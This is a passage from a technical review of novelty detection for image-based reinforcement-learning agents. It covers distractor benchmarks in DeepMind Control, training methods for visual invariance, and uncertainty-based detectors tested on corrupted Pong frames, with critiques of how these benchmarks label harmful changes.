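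| Level | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, static | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The agents' actual score was lower than the product predicts in all 16 combinations of method and level that Stone and colleagues compared. The gap was sometimes small, as for SAC with RAD at the easy static level, where the score was 0.22 against a predicted 0.24. It was larger with moving distractors than with still ones, and at the medium dynamic level the agents kept a third of what the product predicts.

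One possible reason is that each distractor removes a cue that the agent could have used to cope with the others. A recoloured leg still stands out against a plain sky, and a leg in its usual colour may stand out against a street scene, but a recoloured leg can blend into the street. Two changes that each affect only appearance could therefore hide information when combined.

Colour changes at the easy dynamic level lower the score of QT-Opt with RAD by only 3 percent, so they seem nearly harmless. They may do much more damage when the camera is also moving and a video is playing. Anyone deciding in advance which changes a detector should flag therefore has to test the policy on the combined changes.

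### Scores since 2021

Agents have improved a good deal on the suite. *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) presented CoRe, a world-model agent that learns to recognise the correct next image without generating it. The paper also reported scores for a hard level, with strength 0.3 and 60 training videos, which is in the suite's code but not in Stone and colleagues' results. The most recent scores come from *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It presented VIBES, an agent whose world model is trained to keep only what helps to predict rewards and the model's own next internal state. All scores in the table are for moving distractors and 500,000 steps.

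| Agent | Year | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt + RAD | 2021 | 343 | 103 | – |
| CoRe | 2021 | 586 | 480 | 307 |
| HRSSM | 2024 | 599 | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | 2025 | 277 | – | – |
| VIBES | 2026 | 701 | – | – |

DreamerV3, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025, learns by reconstructing whole images, including the background. It does worse here than QT-Opt with RAD did in 2021, so a recent agent is not necessarily robust. Even at the easy level, VIBES scores below the 820 points that QT-Opt with RAD scored without distractors.

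Much of VIBES's lead over CoRe comes from the reaching task, where VIBES scored 930 and CoRe scored 340. Srivastava and colleagues explain that CoRe's training method tends to discard whatever stays constant within an episode, and the target in the reaching task stays constant, as a static distractor does. After a million steps, CoRe's score on this task rose to 552 at the easy level, and its average score at the medium level rose from 480 to 684.

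Other scores reported under the suite's name can be misleading. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) changed only the background, used a random frame at every step instead of a smoothly playing video, and tested a different set of six tasks. Its agent averaged 490 points and DreamerV3 averaged 397, but because of these differences neither figure belongs in the table above. Labels also vary, and *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) uses "DCS-hard" for tests with all three distractors, as opposed to backgrounds alone.

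Islam and Huber's results for individual tasks show that the harm from a distractor depends on the task as well as the agent. When the walker only had to stand, DreamerV3 agents scored 966 with the flickering background, compared with 977 for agents that trained and played without it. In the pole task, the corresponding scores were 125 with the background and 849 without it.

### Labelling a novelty test by damage

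Stone and colleagues did not test a detector, but their curves could provide a graded measure of harm against which to check a detector's alarms. The Atari edits lack such a measure. The following test is based on their data, but they did not run it themselves.

1. Train a policy in the plain scene and record its average score, J₀.
2. Run the same policy, without further training, at each strength of each distractor and record the average score J(β).
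3. Calculate the damage, D(β) = 1 − J(β)/J₀. Call a setting harmful if the damage reaches an amount fixed in advance, such as 0.5.
4. Run the detector on the same episodes and record its novelty scores.
5. Draw each state again without the distractor and measure how far apart the two images are.
6. Check whether the novelty scores follow the damage or only the distance in pixels.

With a limit of 0.5, the half-score points determine which settings are labelled harmful. Suppose the experimenter tests each distractor at strengths from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and scores keep falling as strength rises. Colour changes are then harmful from 0.6 upwards, camera changes from 0.2 upwards, and backgrounds at every strength tested. Because 24 of the 30 settings are harmful, a detector that always raises an alarm would be right 80 percent of the time. A better test would add camera strengths below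 0.2 and background weights below 0.1, where the agents' scores begin to fall.

The six other settings may still be harmful, since an agent at colour strength 0.5 may have lost 40 percent of its score. It would be cleaner to call a change harmless only when the score does not clearly drop, and to report the cases in between separately.

Within one distractor, the order of the novelty scores reveals little about whether a detector measures pixel change or damage. Stronger recolouring increases both, so either kind of detector will put the settings in the same order. The shape of the curve is more informative. The blending formula makes the pixel distance between the video background and the plain sky proportional to the weight, so the distance is ten times as large at weight 1 as at 0.1. The damage has already passed 50 percent at 0.1 and can't exceed 100 percent, so it can at most double.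 A novelty score that rises tenfold over the same range is therefore measuring pixel change.

Comparing settings across distractors gives a sharper test. Colour strengths of 0.3 and 0.5 are below the half-score point, while background weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are above it and so count as harmful. A crude detector could score each setting by the largest change it allows in any pixel. The colour settings would then score 0.3 and 0.5, and the background settings at most 0.1 and 0.2. Both harmful settings would score lower than both colour settings, so the AUC would be 0, the worst possible value.

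Another crude detector could average the change over the whole image. In an invented but plausible example, the body fills 5 percent of the picture and the videos differ from the sky by 0.3 on average. The average colour shift is half the strength, so the colour settings score 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 and 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The backgrounds score 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0285 and 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057. The AUC is now 1, although this detector uses no more information about the policy than the other one. It succeeds because backgrounds happen to cover more of the picture than bodies do.

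A high AUC on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to damage. The experimenter could strengthen the test by comparing settings that change the pixels equally but cause different damage. With the invented numbers, a background weight of about 0.044 changes the average pixel as much as colour strength 0.5. Stone and colleagues report only that the half-score point for backgrounds is below 0.1, so the experimenter would have to run the policy at 0.044 to find out whether the damage differs.

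The suite would need some changes to test novelty detection, because it normally draws new distractors for every episode, whereas a novelty is a lasting change. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) describes a version that draws one distractor at the start and keeps it for all episodes, with an intensity that measures how far it departs from the original scene. This is closer to a robot whose camera has been knocked out of place. But the half-score points would no longer apply, because a fixed colour shift of 0.3 is only the average shift at Stone and colleagues' strength 0.6. The experimenter would also have to switch the distractor on partway through an episode to measure detection delay, because the suite normally shows it from the first frame.

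Each trained policy also needs its own labels. SAC with RAD averaged 762 points on the walking task with a standard error of 184 across five runs, so some runs must have scored far lower than others. Dividing every run's score by the shared average would make a poorly trained policy look damaged before anything had changed. The blind benchmark could help set the bottom of the scale. If a blind agent earns 80 points, a policy that drops from 800 to 80 has lost all the points that depended on sight, but the formula in step 3 gives a damage of only 90 percent.

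Because policies differ in how well they tolerate colour changes, an experimenter can also build a test that a detector can pass only by using information about the policy. At some strengths of colour change, a QT-Opt agent will probably have lost half its score while a SAC agent has not. The experimenter can record one set of states, render them in the new colours and give the same images to a detector for each agent. A detector that uses only the images will return the same novelty scores for both agents, so it will be wrong about one of them.

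## DeepMind Control generalization benchmarks and agents trained to ignore distractors

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark keeps distractors out of training, unlike the combined tests of the Distracting Control Suite, in which agents train with the same kinds of distractor that they later face. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the benchmark to measure how well agents perform in scenes they have never seen. Agents have since become much better at this, partly because researchers train them to respond the same way however the scene looks. That training can also affect a novelty detector that shares part of the agent's network.

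### Four altered scenes

An agent trains for 500,000 steps in one plain scene, then attempts the same task in four altered versions of it. Two of these, "color easy" and "color hard", randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the simulated body. The other two use natural videos to replace only the sky ("video easy") or the entire background ("video hard").

All four settings change only the observation function, and none of them moves the camera. Their strength isn't set on a numerical scale, so they can't be used to plot performance loss against distraction strength, as Stone and colleagues did. The agent receives its last three frames in colour, so two colours can't merge into one shade of grey as they can for many Atari agents. Randomly drawn colours could still make the body almost match the background and hide part of it.

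The table shows average scores over five tasks: walking, standing, swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup and spinning an object with a finger. The averages come from the individual task scores in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, which cover five training runs per task.

| Agent | Color easy | Color hard | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 705 | 497 | 526 | 72 |
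| RAD | 744 | 568 | 521 | 106 |
| PAD | 808 | 652 | 660 | 123 |
| SODA | 891 | 826 | 810 | 442 |

RAD is SAC with random crops, and CURL also learns to match different crops of the same image. PAD adjusts part of its network during testing, and SODA learns from altered images during training.

Hard videos sharply reduced every agent's score. Hansen and Wang found that the weaker agents tended to rely on details such as shadows, which can correlate with reward in the plain scene but may be missing in a test. The hard videos may also remove useful information, because the floor disappears with the rest of the background. SODA's walking score fell from 768 with easy videos to 381 with hard ones. Its standing score, which should depend less on seeing movement over the ground, fell only from 955 to 771.

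Later agents perform much better. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports hard-video scores for its own agent, ACO-MoE, and for earlier agents. The next table compares some of these scores with those from 2020.

| Agent and year of result | Pole | Finger | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD, 2020 | 123 | 56 | 278 |
| PAD, 2026 | 79 | 1 | 802 |
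| SODA, 2020 | 429 | 302 | 771 |
| SODA, 2026 | 346 | 310 | 406 |
| SMG, 2026 | 764 | 910 | 955 |
| ACO-MoE, 2026 | 845 | 490 | 971 |

ACO-MoE scored 971 points for standing, which suggests that hard video backgrounds leave visible nearly everything an agent needs for that task. But the two sets of results conflict sharply for the older agents. SODA scored far higher than PAD for standing in the 2020 figures and far lower in the 2026 ones, and the reason is unclear. A method's published score is therefore a poor guide to whether a background harms a particular policy.

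Researchers have also added new kinds of visual change. *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven categories of distraction, each at two levels, including changes to lighting and camera position as well as colour and background. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes moving cameras and a test that masks a random quarter of each image. The mask can hide the agent's body or the target, so an average over all these tests would mix changes that only affect appearance with changes that remove information.

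### Training on altered images

An image-based agent's network begins with an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The rest of the network uses these features to choose an action. An encoder is invariant to a visual change if it produces the same features with and without the change.

The simplest way to encourage invariance is to alter the training images. Hansen and Wang tried two methods. Random convolution passes the whole image through a filter with random settings, which changes its colours. Random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph from a collection of 1.8 million:

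altered image = 0.5 × original + 0.5 × photograph.

Training a policy directly on altered images can make learning unstable. SODA therefore uses them only to train the encoder:

1. Take a batch of stored images and alter a copy of each one.
2. Pass the altered image through the encoder and a further small network to get 100 numbers.
3. Pass the original image through slowly updated copies of the same networks to get another 100 numbers.
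4. Adjust the encoder so that the first 100 numbers predict the second.
5. Train the policy on original images only, using the same encoder.

The loss in step 4 is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, after scaling both to length 1. The copies in step 3 move 0.5 percent of the way towards the current networks at each update, so the target changes slowly. An encoder that returned the same features for every image would make this loss zero, but the policy couldn't earn rewards using those features, and step 5 pushes the encoder away from that solution.

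With easy videos, agents that trained their policies directly on convolved images averaged 277 points, about half of RAD's 521, while SODA scored 583 with the same alteration. Overlays raised the scores to 743 with direct training and 810 with SODA. The choice of alteration therefore mattered at least as much as SODA's separation of the two kinds of training. SODA with overlays also did well under random colours, although blended photographs look little like recoloured scenes.

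Training on varied images doesn't guarantee invariance to other changes. Agents trained on the same random colours used in the test averaged 503 points with easy videos, slightly less than RAD.

### Adapting the encoder during deployment

Altering the training images requires some guess about what the agent will meet. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, proposed PAD, which continues to train the encoder after deployment. The agent no longer receives rewards at that stage, but it does know which actions it took. PAD uses them as the correct answers to a prediction problem:

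1. Turn two successive images into features with the encoder.
2. Use a separate part of the network to predict the action that the agent took between them.
3. Calculate the squared error between the predicted and actual actions.
4. Adjust the encoder and the action predictor slightly to reduce this error.
5. Choose the next action with the updated encoder. The part of the policy that turns features into actions stays fixed.

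The agent learns to solve the same prediction problem alongside the task during training, so the encoder already produces features suited to both. Predicting the next features from the action would be riskier, because the encoder could reduce the error to zero by returning the same features for every image.

Hansen and colleagues compared PAD with plain SAC and with an agent that learned the same action prediction but did not adapt during the test. Under 100 random colour schemes, the average scores over nine tasks were 467 for SAC, 489 for the agent without adaptation and 532 for PAD. With video backgrounds, the averages over eight tasks were 497, 533 and 569, in the same order. Part of PAD's gain over SAC came from learning the prediction during training, and the rest from adapting during the test.

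The benefit of adaptation can grow over time. Adaptation increased the walking score under random colours by 15 percent in ordinary episodes and by 44 percent in episodes ten times as long. It had little effect on scores in the unchanged scene. A version that discarded each adjustment after one step had smaller gains on most tasks.

PAD can also help when the dynamics change. In a simulated pushing task, Hansen and colleagues changed the object's mass, size and friction, the position of the robot arm and the speed of its tip. Adaptation raised the success rate over 50 configurations from 48 to 76 percent. PAD adjusts the encoder to whatever makes the agent's actions harder to predict from the images, so it doesn't separate changes in appearance from changes in dynamics.

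### Learning features that predict rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, train the encoder on rewards instead. Suppose two images show a walker in the same pose and moving in the same way, one in front of a street and the other in front of a forest. If the agent takes the same sequence of actions from each starting point, the rewards have the same distribution, so a feature that distinguishes the street from the forest does not help predict them.

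Formally, if images o and o′ come from the same state s, then for any fixed sequence of actions a and sequence of rewards r,

p(r | o, a) = p(r | o′, a) = p(r | s, a).

The actions have to be fixed in advance. If the policy chose them from the images, a distracting background could change the actions and therefore the rewards.

The method, called CRESP, trains the encoder as follows:

1. Take a stored image, the next T actions and the T rewards that followed.
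2. Draw T random weights ω₁ to ω_T from a normal distribution.
3. Combine the rewards into one number, u = γω₁r₁ + γ²ω₂r₂ + … + γᵀω_T r_T, where γ is the discount factor.
4. Predict cos u and sin u from the image's features, the actions and the weights.
5. Adjust the encoder and the predictor to reduce the squared errors, using 256 sets of weights for each stored sequence.

For example, with rewards 1, 0 and 1, weights 0.5, 2 and −0.2, and no discounting, u is 0.3 and the targets are its cosine, 0.955, and its sine, 0.296. The average cosines and sines for all possible sets of weights together determine the whole distribution of the rewards, so the encoder has to capture more than their expected values. A later version, CRESP-T, has an additional loss and uses a transformer, a network that can relate actions at different points in the sequence.

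Wang and colleagues tested these agents on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. The agents trained in one, two or three scenes with moving distractors and then faced new distractors of the same type. The scores are not comparable with those from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, where agents train in a plain scene.

| Distractor and agent | One training scene | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
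| Background: DrQ | 499 | 566 | 635 |
| Background: CRESP | 439 | 649 | 674 |
| Background: CRESP-T | 454 | 680 | 672 |
| Colour: DrQ | 402 | 350 | 378 |
| Colour: CRESP | 444 | 526 | 455 |
| Colour: CRESP-T | 461 | 560 | 544 |

Predicting rewards gave the clearest gains with colour changes and more than one training scene. DrQ, which only crops its images, did better with one background. A single scene gives the encoder few examples of the same behaviour against different backgrounds, so learning which differences to ignore may be harder.

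Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent using features that predict only T rewards can lose at most 2γᵀr̄/(1 − γ) in reward, where r̄ bounds the size of any single reward. CRESP worked best with T = 5, which gives a limit of about 190r̄ at a typical γ of 0.99. But rewards in these tasks are never negative, so the discounted total lies between 0 and 100r̄, and no agent could lose more than 100r̄ anyway. The support for CRESP at this length therefore comes from the experiments. Longer sequences would tighten the limit, but they also made the rewards more variable and the features harder to learn.

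The method assumes that every image determines the state uniquely. This holds for many changes of background or colour, but not for a mask over the walker's leg.

### What a detector can still pick up

No published study appears to have tested a novelty detector on either the DMControl Generalization Benchmark or the Distracting Control Suite, so the effects of these training methods on detection mostly have to be inferred.

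A detector that compares raw pixels with the training images should respond to a hard video whichever agent is used, but a detector that uses the agent's features may not. If the encoder is perfectly invariant to the video, the features and novelty scores are the same with and without it, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever formula the detector applies.

This kind of miss does no harm if the change is purely visual and the policy uses the same features as the detector. The policy acts as before and the environment's rules haven't changed, so the average score stays the same. If a purely visual change does lower the score, the features must have changed. SODA scored much lower with hard videos than with easy ones, so its encoder can't be invariant to the difference between them. A detector that uses SODA's features therefore has at least some information about that difference.

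It could still fail to raise an alarm, because unusual images can produce ordinary features. For example, if a video hides the ball, the encoder might produce the features of a ball resting in the cup. As with the frozen paddle in Pong, a world model would have a better chance of detecting this than a detector that scores single images, because the ball would seem to have jumped into the cup.

Ignoring a harmless-looking visual change is more dangerous when the change is a sign of something else. Hansen and colleagues tested a real robot that pushed a cube across a table, then covered the table with a patterned cloth that also greatly increased friction. The plain SAC agent's success rate fell from 88 to 60 percent, with 25 attempts in each condition. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the pattern and the friction, but the pattern was visible before the robot touched the cube,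 and an encoder trained to ignore table patterns would discard that early warning.

The table shows the expected results of two detectors, assuming the encoder is invariant to the cloth's pattern and the first video but not to the second video.

| Change | Detector that reads pixels | Detector that reads the agent's features |
|---|---|---|
| Video that leaves the policy's score the same | Alarm | No alarm |
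| Video that lowers the policy's score | Alarm | Alarm possible, since the features differ |
| Patterned cloth with more friction | Alarm from the first image | No alarm until the cube moves unusually |
| More friction with no visible sign | No alarm until the cube moves unusually | No alarm until the cube moves unusually |

Similarly, if a robot trained in an empty simulation with random overlays and a person then walks into its workspace, its encoder may treat the person much like another photograph blended into the background. The robot would carry on as usual, as it should with a photograph, though this may be the wrong response when a person is present.

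PAD raises another problem because its encoder changes during the test. A detector fitted to the original features might respond to the encoder's adjustments instead of changes in the scene, or its novelty score might fall as the encoder adapts. Keeping a frozen copy of the original encoder for the detector would avoid this. PAD's error in predicting actions could also serve as a novelty score, since it requires no rewards. This error should be highest just after a change, so averaging it over a long episode could hide the increase. A later fall in the error would not mean that the environment had returned to normal, since the agent may have adapted to the change, such as a heavier object.

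Wang and colleagues made the only direct measurement that bears on these inferences. They recorded 100,000 steps with 20 backgrounds not used in training, then trained a small classifier to identify the background from each agent's features. The classifier did worse with features from CRESP and CRESP-T than with those from DrQ and three other methods. A second network, used to recover the state of the body, did best with the CRESP and CRESP-T features. So these two encoders kept more information about the body and less about the background than the others did.

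This supports the idea that a detector would find new backgrounds harder to recognise from CRESP's features. But the classifier learned to tell new backgrounds from one another using labelled examples of all 20, whereas a novelty detector has to tell new backgrounds from old ones without any examples of the change. CRESP's features may contain less information about the background and still contain enough for a detector to raise an alarm.

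In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's features into "content" and "style" and give the policy only the content. They train the content features to stay the same when the image is altered and, together with the action, to predict the next content features. A novelty detector could monitor the style features for changes in appearance and the content features for changes that might affect the policy, but nobody seems to have tried this. Training combines content from altered images with style only from unaltered ones, so it is hard to predict how the style features would respond to a new background.

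### Detectors tested on other changes

The closest detector studies use similar agents but different changes from those in the generalization benchmarks. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their world-model detector on DeepMind Control tasks with changes from the RealWorldRL Suite. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes an image-based agent that detects changes by measuring how far an image's features are from the average for familiar images. The changes tested were physical, such as a heavier torso. The detector could miss a new background if the encoder were invariant to it, but these changes don't test that.

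*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses the world model of a DreamerV3 agent to predict observations and rewards. The method flags a change when either prediction error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The paper uses both errors because reward errors can come late or rarely, while observation errors don't show how a change affects the task. But since either error is enough, a new background could raise the observation error and trigger an alarm even if the agent performed as well as before.

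## Pong with corrupted frames: uncertainty in the agent's own value estimates

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, on purely visual changes to an Atari game. They degraded the screen images of Pong and checked whether the agent's own estimates of future points became less certain. The benchmark also changes the physics of a pole on a cart and of a swinging pendulum, but agents in those tasks receive numbers instead of images.

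The Pong agent is a DQN, so the detector uses the same value estimates that determine the agent's actions. This gives it some information about the policy, unlike a detector that only compares pixels.

### Four ways to degrade a frame

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used an image-corruption software package to make 20 altered versions of Pong, applying four corruptions at five strengths each.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
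|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | Share of pixels p | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Motion blur | Radius ρ, spread σ | 10, 3 | 15, 5 | 15, 8 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
| Pixelation | Scale f | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel,

x′ = x + N(0, σ).

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest setting has a standard deviation of more than a third of the range. Impulse noise sets a fraction p of the image's pixels to the darkest or brightest possible value. At the strongest setting, this would affect about 1,900 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 image.

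Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form a (2ρ + 1) by (2ρ + 1) grid, which is 31 by 31 at strength 3. The blur runs at a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way. Pixelation shrinks the image to f times its width and height, then enlarges it again. At the strongest setting, an 84 by 84 image shrinks to 21 by 21, so every 16 pixels merge into one.

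All four corruptions leave Pong's rules and rewards unchanged, but they probably differ in how much information they hide. If the ball covers eight pixels, the strongest Gaussian noise changes their average by only about 0.38/√8 = 0.13, so a network that averages neighbouring pixels could still find a bright ball. Strong blur or pixelation can fade a small ball into the background. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did not train agents on the corrupted frames, so it is unclear how much useful information remains in them.

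### From value estimates to a novelty score

A single DQN network gives one estimate per action and no sign of how reliable it is. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared three ways to get several estimates from the same frame, with the spread between them as the novelty score:

- **Monte Carlo dropout** keeps switching off random parts of the network after training has finished. The detector runs the same frame through the network several times and gets a slightly different estimate each time.
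- **Monte Carlo DropConnect** works the same way but removes random connections between units instead of the units themselves.
- **An ensemble** consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Each gives one estimate.

Training pushes the estimates towards the same values on familiar frames but doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones, so a large spread suggests that the frame is new. The invented example below shows how five ensemble members might value moving the paddle up.

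| Frame | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Noisy | 2.6, 0.9, 1.8, 3.1, 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Blurred | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the detector raises an alarm only at the noisy frame, where the average estimate is the same as for the clean frame. If the averages for the other actions are also unchanged, an agent that acts on the averages will make the same move in both frames. The blurred frame causes all five networks to make the same kind of error, but the detector raises no alarm for it.

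### Results in Pong

The table shows the average AUC over five trials, with the standard deviation between trials.

| Corruption | Strength | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 0.681 ± 0.022 | 0.635 ± 0.011 |
| Gaussian noise | 4 | 0.744 ± 0.006 | 0.731 ± 0.003 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.815 ± 0.012 | 0.825 ± 0.005 |
| Impulse noise | 3 | 0.691 ± 0.014 | 0.652 ± 0.002 |
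| Impulse noise | 4 | 0.756 ± 0.014 | 0.759 ± 0.008 |
| Impulse noise | 5 | 0.814 ± 0.010 | 0.830 ± 0.004 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 0.695 ± 0.011 | 0.897 ± 0.011 |
| Motion blur | 4 | 0.668 ± 0.011 | 0.859 ± 0.002 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 0.665 ± 0.015 | 0.834 ± 0.008 |
| Pixelation | 3 | 0.589 ± 0.012 | 0.823 ± 0.000 |
| Pixelation | 4 | 0.558 ± 0.005 | 0.634 ± 0.000 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro give no Pong results for dropout. They mention that it was hard to find a dropout rate that still let agents learn the original tasks. In the pendulum task, dropout reached an average AUC of 0.684 on its best version, compared with 0.602 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's lead in Pong may not carry over to other agents.

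Under both kinds of noise, detection improved as the noise grew stronger. DropConnect was ahead of the ensemble at strength 3, and the ensemble was slightly ahead at strength 5. The ensemble had the best score for each type of corruption but did not lead at every strength, so Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's statement that it was better across all corruptions holds only for the best scores.

The ensemble was far better at detecting blur and pixelation, but both methods got worse as these corruptions grew stronger. Shrinking the image to 30 percent instead of 40 percent reduced the ensemble's AUC from 0.82 to 0.63. This may be because strong pixelation erases the ball, leaving a frame much like those between points, when no ball is in play. The networks would then agree on an ordinary value, as with the blurred frame in the example. If so, the detector is least reliable when the agent can no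 longer see the ball.

The five trials probably reused the same trained networks, so the small differences between them are weaker evidence of reproducibility than Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro take them to be. The ensemble's AUC under pixelation was identical in all five. Neither pixelation nor a trained ensemble has a random element, but newly trained networks would almost certainly have given slightly different results. If the networks were reused, the standard deviations reflect only chance in the corruptions, the dropped connections and the games, and a fresh training run could change the AUC by much more.

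These AUCs seem to compare individual frames, so they may understate how well a practical detector would work. Because a novelty lasts, a detector can average its scores over many frames before it decides. If the scores of clean and corrupted frames follow normal distributions with the same spread, averaging nine independent frames would raise an AUC of 0.73 to about 0.97. But successive frames of Pong show almost the same scene, so a real detector would probably need many more than nine, and waiting for them would delay the alarm.

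### Only the versions on which the agent fails

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first ran the trained agent on each altered version, then evaluated the detectors only on the versions where the agent failed.

Without this step, the test would count any harmless changes as cases to detect and penalise a detector for correctly not flagging them.

But the step also removes the cases that would reveal needless alarms. The red wall in Breakout, for example, did not clearly harm most of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested, so a benchmark built this way would leave it out for those agents. An alarm then counts as false only on frames from the unchanged game. A detector that responds to any visible difference can therefore get the same AUC as one that responds only to harmful differences.

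The ensemble's AUC of 0.897 for blur at strength 3 shows how much this could matter. Suppose an experimenter replaces half of the clean frames with frames whose corruption is harmless. If the detector gives these the same range of scores as the harmful blur, its AUC on that half is 0.5, and the overall figure is

0.5 × 0.897 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

If the detector scores the harmless frames like clean ones, the AUC stays at about 0.90. The published results fit either possibility.

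Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also don't define failure or report the agents' scores. In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins, so an agent that used to win 21–1 and now wins 21–11 has become much worse but still wins every game. Whether an agent fails could also depend on the method, because the DropConnect network and the ensemble are different policies, and a corruption that makes one fail might not change the other's score.

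This step also does not fully explain which results appear in the paper. The paper reports results for 11 of the 20 versions of Pong, and none for strengths 1 and 2 of any corruption. The weaker corruptions may be missing because the agent coped with them, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro say that agents in the visual task failed on almost all versions. The strongest pixelation is missing too, although an agent that fails at strength 4 is unlikely to recover at strength 5. If the detectors did badly on the missing versions, the table overstates their performance.

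A revised test could keep all 20 versions, publish the agent's score on each, and label each version by the damage it causes. The strength settings of the Distracting Control Suite would allow this kind of labeling. If agents do fail on almost all the versions, the experimenter would also need weaker corruptions, or an agent trained with noise, to get enough harmless cases.

### Distance from familiar features

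A detector can also work with one network and no repeated estimates. In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) score a frame by how far its features lie from those of familiar frames. Their method, MDX, groups the familiar frames by the agent's action and measures distance within these groups.

Ordinary distance would treat all features alike, although some vary widely during normal play and others hardly at all. MDX uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this variation into account. For a frame with features f, the squared distance from a group is

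D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the group's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose two unrelated features both have an average of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A frame with features (2, 0) has D² = 2²/1² = 4. A frame with features (0, 1) is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but its D² is 1²/0.1² = 100, because the second feature is almost never that far from its average.

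MDX treats the alarm as a statistical test. If the features follow a normal distribution, the share of familiar frames that should exceed any value of D² can be calculated. With two features, 5 percent should exceed 5.99, so a threshold of 5.99 would flag the second frame in the example and accept the first.

A few odd frames in the training data can distort the average and covariance, so Zhang and colleagues add a robust version that limits their influence. Real features also may not follow a normal distribution, so another version uses conformal inference, which doesn't assume one. In its simplest form, conformal inference compares a new frame's score with scores from familiar frames that the experimenter has held back, and the detector raises an alarm if the new score is higher than 95 percent of them.

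Zhang and colleagues tested MDX on Atari games, classical control tasks and driving scenarios, and concluded that it is effective. Their tests covered random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states. An attacker designs an adversarial change to mislead the network, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. Such a change is roughly the opposite of the red wall in Breakout, and a detector that uses features is more likely to rank the two correctly than one that counts altered pixels.

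MDX's stated aim is to raise an alarm when agents' decision-making systems meet "unfamiliar observations that they are not equipped to handle". The distance measures only whether an observation is unfamiliar. An agent may still handle a frame whose features lie far from the average, if the shift doesn't change the best action. MDX is meant to flag random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states, so success on them doesn't show how often it would also flag harmless changes.

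### OOD-RL-Bench and the choice of comparison frames

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) provides a common framework for comparing detectors, including ones based on Mahalanobis distance and on disagreement within an ensemble. The paper demonstrates the framework on LunarLander, a game in which the agent uses engines to land a spacecraft. The agent and the detectors receive no images, only eight numbers that describe the craft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contact, so the results do not show how the detectors would perform on corrupted frames.

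Ensemble disagreement had an average AUC of 0.720 over nine kinds of fault, compared with 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. The members of this ensemble predict the next state, whereas those in Pong estimate future points, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods described above.

The framework suggests a better way to choose comparison frames for Pong. Mittag and colleagues add sensor noise to recordings of completed flights, so the noisy and clean versions show the same events. In Pong, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro apparently let the agent play with corrupted frames. A failing agent loses points and reaches positions a good agent rarely sees, and its value estimates may be uncertain there even without noise. Part of the AUC could therefore come from these unfamiliar positions rather than from the corruption itself. Adding the same noise to recordings of normal games would separate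 the two effects, though it would not show whether the noise harmed the agent's play.

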